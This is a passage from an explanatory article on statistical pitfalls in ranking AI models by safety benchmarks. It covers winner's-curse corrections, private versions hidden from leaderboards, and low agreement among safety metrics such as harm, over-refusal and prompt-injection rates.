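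The draws are smaller than the full test because the ordinary bootstrap works badly when models are nearly tied. It treats small gaps in the observed scores as real, even if they are due to chance. In a smaller draw, sampling error is large enough to change the order of models with similar scores, but usually not of models whose scores are far apart.

If the three sets of responses on the company's harm test were independent, this method would raise B's estimated harm rate from 2.0% to about 2.4% to correct for luck.

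Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks, all measuring capability or answer quality rather than safety. The adjustments to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceeded one point. The largest was for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and the adjustment reduced both to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this adjustment.

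In the same draws, the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each ranked first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed system ranked first 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues used 80% rank intervals to put 13 of the 173 systems in the top tier. With 95% intervals, the tier would contain 24.

One test of RULER ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after it. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the average bias fell from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The adjustment is therefore better at correcting a leaderboard on average than at finding one model's true score. It can also overcorrect. When one simulated model's true score was 10 points above another's, luck added less than 0.01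 points to the winner's score on average, but RULER subtracted 0.18.

For a low harm rate, the adjustment would usually be smaller in percentage points but could be much larger relative to the rate itself. In the example of ten equal models, the lowest measured harm rate is more than 40% below the true rate purely by luck.

RULER adjusts the score but doesn't give a confidence interval for the winner's true performance. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey addressed that problem in *Inference on Winners* (2024). *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that their conditional method uses the distribution of the winner's score across only those repetitions of the test that the same option would have won.

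In the example, B won on harm with a rate of 2.0% and would have lost with a rate above A's 3.0%. Accounting for this, with the standard error kept at 0.70 points, changes B's 95% interval from 0.6–3.4% to about 0.6–4.1%. If A had given nine harmful responses instead of 12, B would have won by one response, and the upper end of its interval would be about 9%. When the top options are almost tied, the interval can even become infinitely long.

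Andrews and colleagues therefore also proposed a hybrid, which limits the conditional interval using a wider interval that is valid for all the options at once. But the hybrid has a weaker guarantee, according to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024). Its 95% coverage is guaranteed across all repetitions of the test, whichever model wins, but not among only the repetitions that B wins. That is probably enough for a company that follows the same procedure for every release. A regulator investigating B might want the conditional guarantee, which *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) shows is strictly stronger.

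### Versions that nobody else sees

All these adjustments require the scores of the losing models. A developer may have tested many versions of a model and published scores for only the best one, in which case an outside reader can't make the adjustments.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena had allowed some developers to do this on its public leaderboard. Meta was testing 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Developers didn't have to publish the results of every version. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the study also covers Cohere's private tests.

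The study tested the effect of choosing between versions by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the margins of error of about 20 points either way, so a developer could have gained four places by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The study also simulated larger numbers of versions, but its figures conflict. The summary reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20.

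A safety team can produce the same bias without meaning to mislead anyone. It might train a dozen versions of a model with different safety settings, run the harm test on each, release the one with the lowest rate and report that rate in the system card.

Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden versions a published lead can withstand. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, they suppose that a developer tested k versions and compared the best with one fixed competitor. If every version is truly only as good as the competitor, the probability that the best one leads by more than m is

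the average over G of 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ) )^k,

where m is in units of one score's standard error, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the versions' scores. G is the luck that all the leads share, including the competitor's own luck. For a given G, the k-th power is the probability that every version stays below m. A reader can increase k until the total probability exceeds 5%, and the last value before that is the largest number of versions the lead can withstand.

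The size of the correction depends on ρ, the correlation between versions, which an outsider can't observe. If the versions are nearly identical, testing more of them only slightly raises the chance that one scores well by luck. In illustrative cases, 27 correlated versions required the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

Even a developer could easily measure the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on two benchmarks. Across all the questions, the correlation between versions was about 0.90. But the ranking used a plain average of the two scores, and the smaller benchmark contributed 91% of that average's sampling variance. The versions' results were less correlated on that benchmark, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they treated the larger benchmark's subjects, rather than its individual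 questions, as the sample.

They then examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Only three gaps were significant before any correction for hidden versions, so the correction could change the verdict on only those three. The top-ranked model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, which stayed significant with 11 hidden versions under Bonferroni's correction, whatever the correlation between versions. To stay significant with 27, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69 between every pair of versions, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on a later edition of the leaderboard passed every check with 27 versions.

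A reader can do the Bonferroni calculation by hand, dividing 0.05 by the one-sided p-value. B's lead over C on harm has a one-sided p-value of 0.010, so it remains significant if B's developer chose B from up to four versions on this test. C's lead over A on over-refusal remains significant if C was chosen from up to 12.

### What a developer would need to disclose

Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish the score of every submitted version, with no option to withdraw it, and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Yang and Chen ask for the number of candidates and a record showing that the developer finalized the list before seeing any benchmark results. Their method does not cover a developer who looks at the results, changes the model and tests it again, because each new version then depends on random variation in the earlier results.

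A reader who knows only the number of versions can make only a rough correction. With every version's score, the reader can estimate how much the versions truly differ. With results for each prompt, the reader can also calculate the correlations and run RULER or a resampling test. The developer should list every metric it measured, including any it didn't report, and state whether it used the published prompts to choose the model.

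Suppose B's developer disclosed that B had the lowest measured harm rate of eight versions tested on the same 400 prompts. If all eight were equally safe and their measurement errors were independent, a measured rate of 2.0% for B would suggest a true rate of about 3.3%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it would suggest about 2.8%. If the developer then tested B on 400 new prompts and published the result whatever it was, the reader could use the new rate without correcting for the other seven versions.

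## Whether safety metrics agree enough to be combined

The company has to correct for nine comparisons partly because it uses three metrics. Averaging the three rates into one safety score would leave only three comparisons and give customers one number to read. Whether averaging makes sense depends on how similarly the metrics rank the models.

If the metrics all measure one underlying quality, each with its own errors, the errors partly cancel in the average. For k metrics on a common scale, with an average correlation of r across models, the share of the average's variance that comes from what the metrics have in common is

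kr / ( 1 + (k − 1)r ).

With three metrics and a correlation of 0.6, that share is 82%, compared with 60% for a single metric. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 25%. The average then mostly reflects three separate results, and models with the same average can fail in very different ways. For example, B and C fail differently but tie when all failures count equally.

Researchers often summarise the agreement among several rankings with Kendall's W. For n metrics that each rank m models,

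W = 12S / ( n²(m³ − m) ),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings give 1/n on average. In the example, the rank totals are 8 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so S is 8 and W is 0.44. As with the Friedman test on the same ranks, three models are too few to show whether the metrics agree, so the company has to rely on studies that tested more.

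### How sampling error weakens agreement

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to reach a target. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), below the 0.25 expected if the rankings were unrelated. Results for half of the models appear below, and higher rates are worse.

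| Failure rate | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

AgentHarm and InjecAgent had only 50 prompts per model here, and small tests make agreement look weaker than it is. If V is the variance of the true rates across models and S is now the sampling variance of one model's score, the reliability of a benchmark is V / (V + S), the same ratio that partial pooling uses. Then

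measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √( reliability of the first × reliability of the second ).

With 50 prompts, a rate near 20% has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, the reliability is 36 / (36 + 32), or 0.53. Two such benchmarks would correlate at only about 0.53 even if they measured the same quality.

| Prompts per model | Expected correlation, true rates differ by 6 points | Expected correlation, true rates differ by 2 points |
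|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

(The differences are standard deviations, for failure rates near 20% and independent errors.)

This explains some of what Li and colleagues found. Excluding Grok, ten models had AgentHarm results. They scored between 4% and 20%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points and a typical standard error of 4.1. More than half of the variance among their scores could therefore be sampling error. All ten scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could not rank them.

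Sampling error pulls correlations towards zero, but AgentDojo's ranking, based on 250 prompts per model, tended to run opposite to ODCV-Bench's (a Kendall's tau of −0.53, not significant after correction for six pairs). Grok failed far more often than GPT-5.4 on AgentHarm (74% against 4%) and far less often on AgentDojo (40% against 100%). Both gaps are much larger than the confidence intervals, so more prompts would not remove that reversal.

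The low overall agreement depends heavily on AgentDojo. If its ranking were reversed, the average correlation among the three informative benchmarks would be about +0.4 instead of −0.2. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the ranking, because the four AgentDojo workspaces with enough data ranked the models similarly, but a fault in set-up or scoring shared by every workspace would produce the same similarity. Li and colleagues regard the 100% rates as genuine vulnerability, and they may be right. However, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of prompt injections in a different test, so the scoring is worth checking.

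### A trade-off that disappeared

A study can also have too few models, even if it has plenty of prompts. When two rankings are unrelated, the correlation between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√(m − 1) across samples of m models. This standard deviation is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that an apparent trade-off between two safety metrics disappeared when they included more models. They compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. On the first seven models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless was −0.64. On 18 models it was +0.02. About a quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction,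 roughly what unrelated rankings would produce.

A shortage of prompts can't explain the near-zero correlation across 18 models. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half, compared the two sets of scores, and estimated that each full benchmark had a reliability of at least 0.96. AgentHarm reached that level with only 44 tasks because the models' scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points. By the formula above, this much sampling error would reduce a true correlation by only about 4%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of models. When one developer at a time was dropped, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

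AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful compliance under jailbreaks, which measure similar behaviour, did agree. Their correlation was +0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, although the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. An evaluator could reasonably average those two. Averaging either with R-Judge would mix what a model does with what it recognises. R-Judge's headline score is also flawed, because a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

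### Benchmarks with the same label

Evaluators often combine tests by name, averaging all the "bias" tests into one score and all the "refusal" tests into another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether scores on benchmarks with the same label are correlated. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks that could not rank the models reliably, and grouped the rest by the concept each was meant to measure. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety concepts than for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 0.38 lower among models released since October 2024. Many pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

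Most of this gap is probably real, because the benchmarks had up to 1,000 items each. With 1,000 items and a rate near 20%, sampling error could lower a correlation by 0.29 only if the models' true rates had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points or less. The 53 models ranged from half a billion parameters to frontier systems and surely differed by more than that on most tests. Noise could still have lowered the correlations somewhat for smaller benchmarks and for those where most models scored nearly the same.

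Test design explained much of the pattern. Scores for gender bias and race bias from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge also predicted their agreement better than whether they measured the same concept. If three tests agree because they share a format, averaging them reinforces any error the format introduces.

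Safety metrics can also agree because they partly measure general ability. In BBQ, a widely used bias test, a model might read only that Maria and John go to the gym and then have to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so including it in a safety average would partly reward capability.

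### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest case of metrics that can oppose each other. Making a model stricter improves its refusal of harmful requests but worsens its treatment of harmless ones. The studies disagree about how strong this trade-off is across models. With both metrics scored so that higher is better, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found −0.84 on freshly generated prompts chosen to separate the models. Al Hasan and Biswas had found −0.03 across 21 open-weight models. The prompts probably explain some of the difference, because harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones reveal strictness more clearly.

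Averaging two metrics with a strong negative correlation removes most of the variation between models. If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of −0.84, the variance of their average is (1 − 0.84)/2, or 8% of either score's variance. The remaining variation is useful because it reflects how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. But if 10% of each score's variance were independent sampling error, that error would make up more than 60% of the average's variance. An index that averages refusal with compliance therefore needs larger tests than either metric alone.

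A release gate with a separate tolerance for each metric prevents a gain on one metric from cancelling a loss on another, and it blocks a candidate that differs from the incumbent only in being much stricter or much more lenient. A Pareto frontier also keeps the trade-off visible, but it may not narrow the choice. If two metrics ranked the models in exactly opposite orders, every model would be on the frontier.

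### When a safety score mixes different tests

Deniz and colleagues showed that averaging different safety tests can produce a misleading score. They compared models' safety scores on aiXamine, a leaderboard that averages nine tests, with the same models' safety on a new set of harmful prompts that none of them had seen. The rank correlation between the two was −0.04.

Seven of the nine tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests. The other two measured whether content-moderation software flagged the models' output, and their scores had a weak negative correlation with the new results. When the researchers averaged only the seven refusal tests, the correlation with the new results rose to 0.85. Sampling error can't explain the change, because the new set had almost 1,800 prompts and produced nearly the same ranking when the researchers regenerated it.

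Two tests could outweigh seven because the tests on which scores vary most have the most influence on a plain average. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models refused 98% to 99% of the new harmful prompts but scored about 42% on one of the moderation tests. A model with 98% on seven tests and 42% on two would average 85.6%. Qwen 3.5 27B had that same average and ranked last among the 14 models in the main comparison, although it came third on the new prompts.

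The new prompts are a refusal test, which gave refusal tests an advantage in predicting the results, so the comparison doesn't establish that moderation scores are useless. The near-zero figure also depends on which models are included. On ten models that another leaderboard, HELM Safety, had also tested, the mixed aiXamine score correlated at 0.64 with the new results. HELM's own mixed average reached 0.77, slightly more than the 0.72 for its refusal tests alone. Mixing tests therefore doesn't always make a ranking worse, but a reader can't tell from the average whether it has.

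Even a single metric can obscure this kind of disagreement. The researchers hid the same personal data in documents and asked for it in six ways. GPT-5 leaked it in 93% of requests to paraphrase a text and in none of the requests worded as database queries. Its overall safe rate of 53% is far from both results. A company whose assistant summarises customer records should set its limit on the results for paraphrases and summaries.

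### Diversity and stability

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) provides a theoretical counterpart to these results by treating a benchmark as an election in which tasks are voters and models are candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with at least three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can handle every possible set of votes while meeting three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, no single voter dictates the result, and the order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.

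Methods based on average ranks violate the last condition. In the example, B has a better average rank than C. Suppose C's developer enters three more versions of C, with over-refusal rates of 5%, 6% and 7% and worse results than A, B and C on the other two metrics. B falls from second to fifth on over-refusal, which raises its rank total from 4 to 7. C now wins with a total of 6, although the test results for B and C have not changed.

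Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, but the result depends on each metric's scale. With equal weights, B and C both total 18. If the evaluators doubled the size of the attack test by adding attacks that never work on any model, every attack success rate would halve. The order on that metric would stay the same, but B's total would fall to 14 and C's to 13.5.

Zhang and Hardt measured how far irrelevant changes like these could reorder the models on 18 benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. They defined a benchmark's diversity as 1 − W, so it is high when the tasks disagree. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to the changes. One task copied many times gives a perfectly stable ranking with no diversity, while random rankings give maximum diversity and no stability. None of the benchmarks did better than a straight-line trade-off between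 those extremes. But Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes, so an ordinary update to a benchmark would usually reorder the models less.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that Arrow's theorem assumes metrics can rank models in any combination of orders, which real metrics may not do. For example, the metrics may be single-peaked, which means the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority voting between pairs of models then gives a consistent order. The company's metrics fit this pattern with the models in the order A, B, C. B beats C on two of the three metrics, C beats A on two, and B beats A on all three.

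On HELM's results for MMLU, the pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. But in 51 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues could find three models and three metrics that produced a circular majority, and in 44 they could reverse the order of two models by adding another. Their metrics included accuracy, speed and length of answer, so these frequencies may differ for safety metrics. A consistent majority can also be a poor guide. If models differ only in strictness, a majority vote of two harm tests and one over-refusal test will always select the stricter model, and adding two more over-refusal tests will reverse the choice.

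Later papers extend the comparison with voting. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's data as a way of manipulating the vote. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence behind leaderboard claims, says a ranking that depends on a few tasks may reflect either a diverse benchmark or a poorly balanced one. It calls the relationship between task diversity and stability an open question.

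### Combining metrics that disagree

A combined score can be valid even when its components show low agreement. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs that need not be correlated. An expected loss similarly adds up the harms from different failures, and those harms count whether or not models that do badly on one metric also do badly on another.

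When metrics disagree, a combined score depends much more on which metrics it includes and how it weights them. In *BenchScope* (2026), random weights on six capability benchmarks changed the top model in 38% of trials, and the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking even more than the weights did. Safety benchmarks agree with each other less than capability benchmarks do, so a combined safety score is probably at least as sensitive to these choices. Developers who publish a combined safety score should also publish the score for each metric in it.

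Disagreement between metrics affects a gate less, because correlations between them change how often a good candidate passes but not the gate's 5% limit. If a candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of three tests, it passes all three 90% of the time when the failures always happen together, and 70% of the time when no two failures ever do.

Before computing a frontier, the evaluator should average the tests that measure the same quality. Otherwise, five noisy tests of one quality can leave several models on the measured frontier only because each was lucky on a different test. The evaluator should keep tests of different qualities separate, even though this makes the frontier larger.

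The company could therefore keep over-refusal and prompt injection separate, and average several tests of harmful responses into one harm score if those tests rank models similarly. It can't check whether they do with only A, B and C. But Desai and colleagues have released their scores for all 53 models, including scores on several public tests of refusal and over-refusal, so the company could check how well those tests agree before paying to run them.
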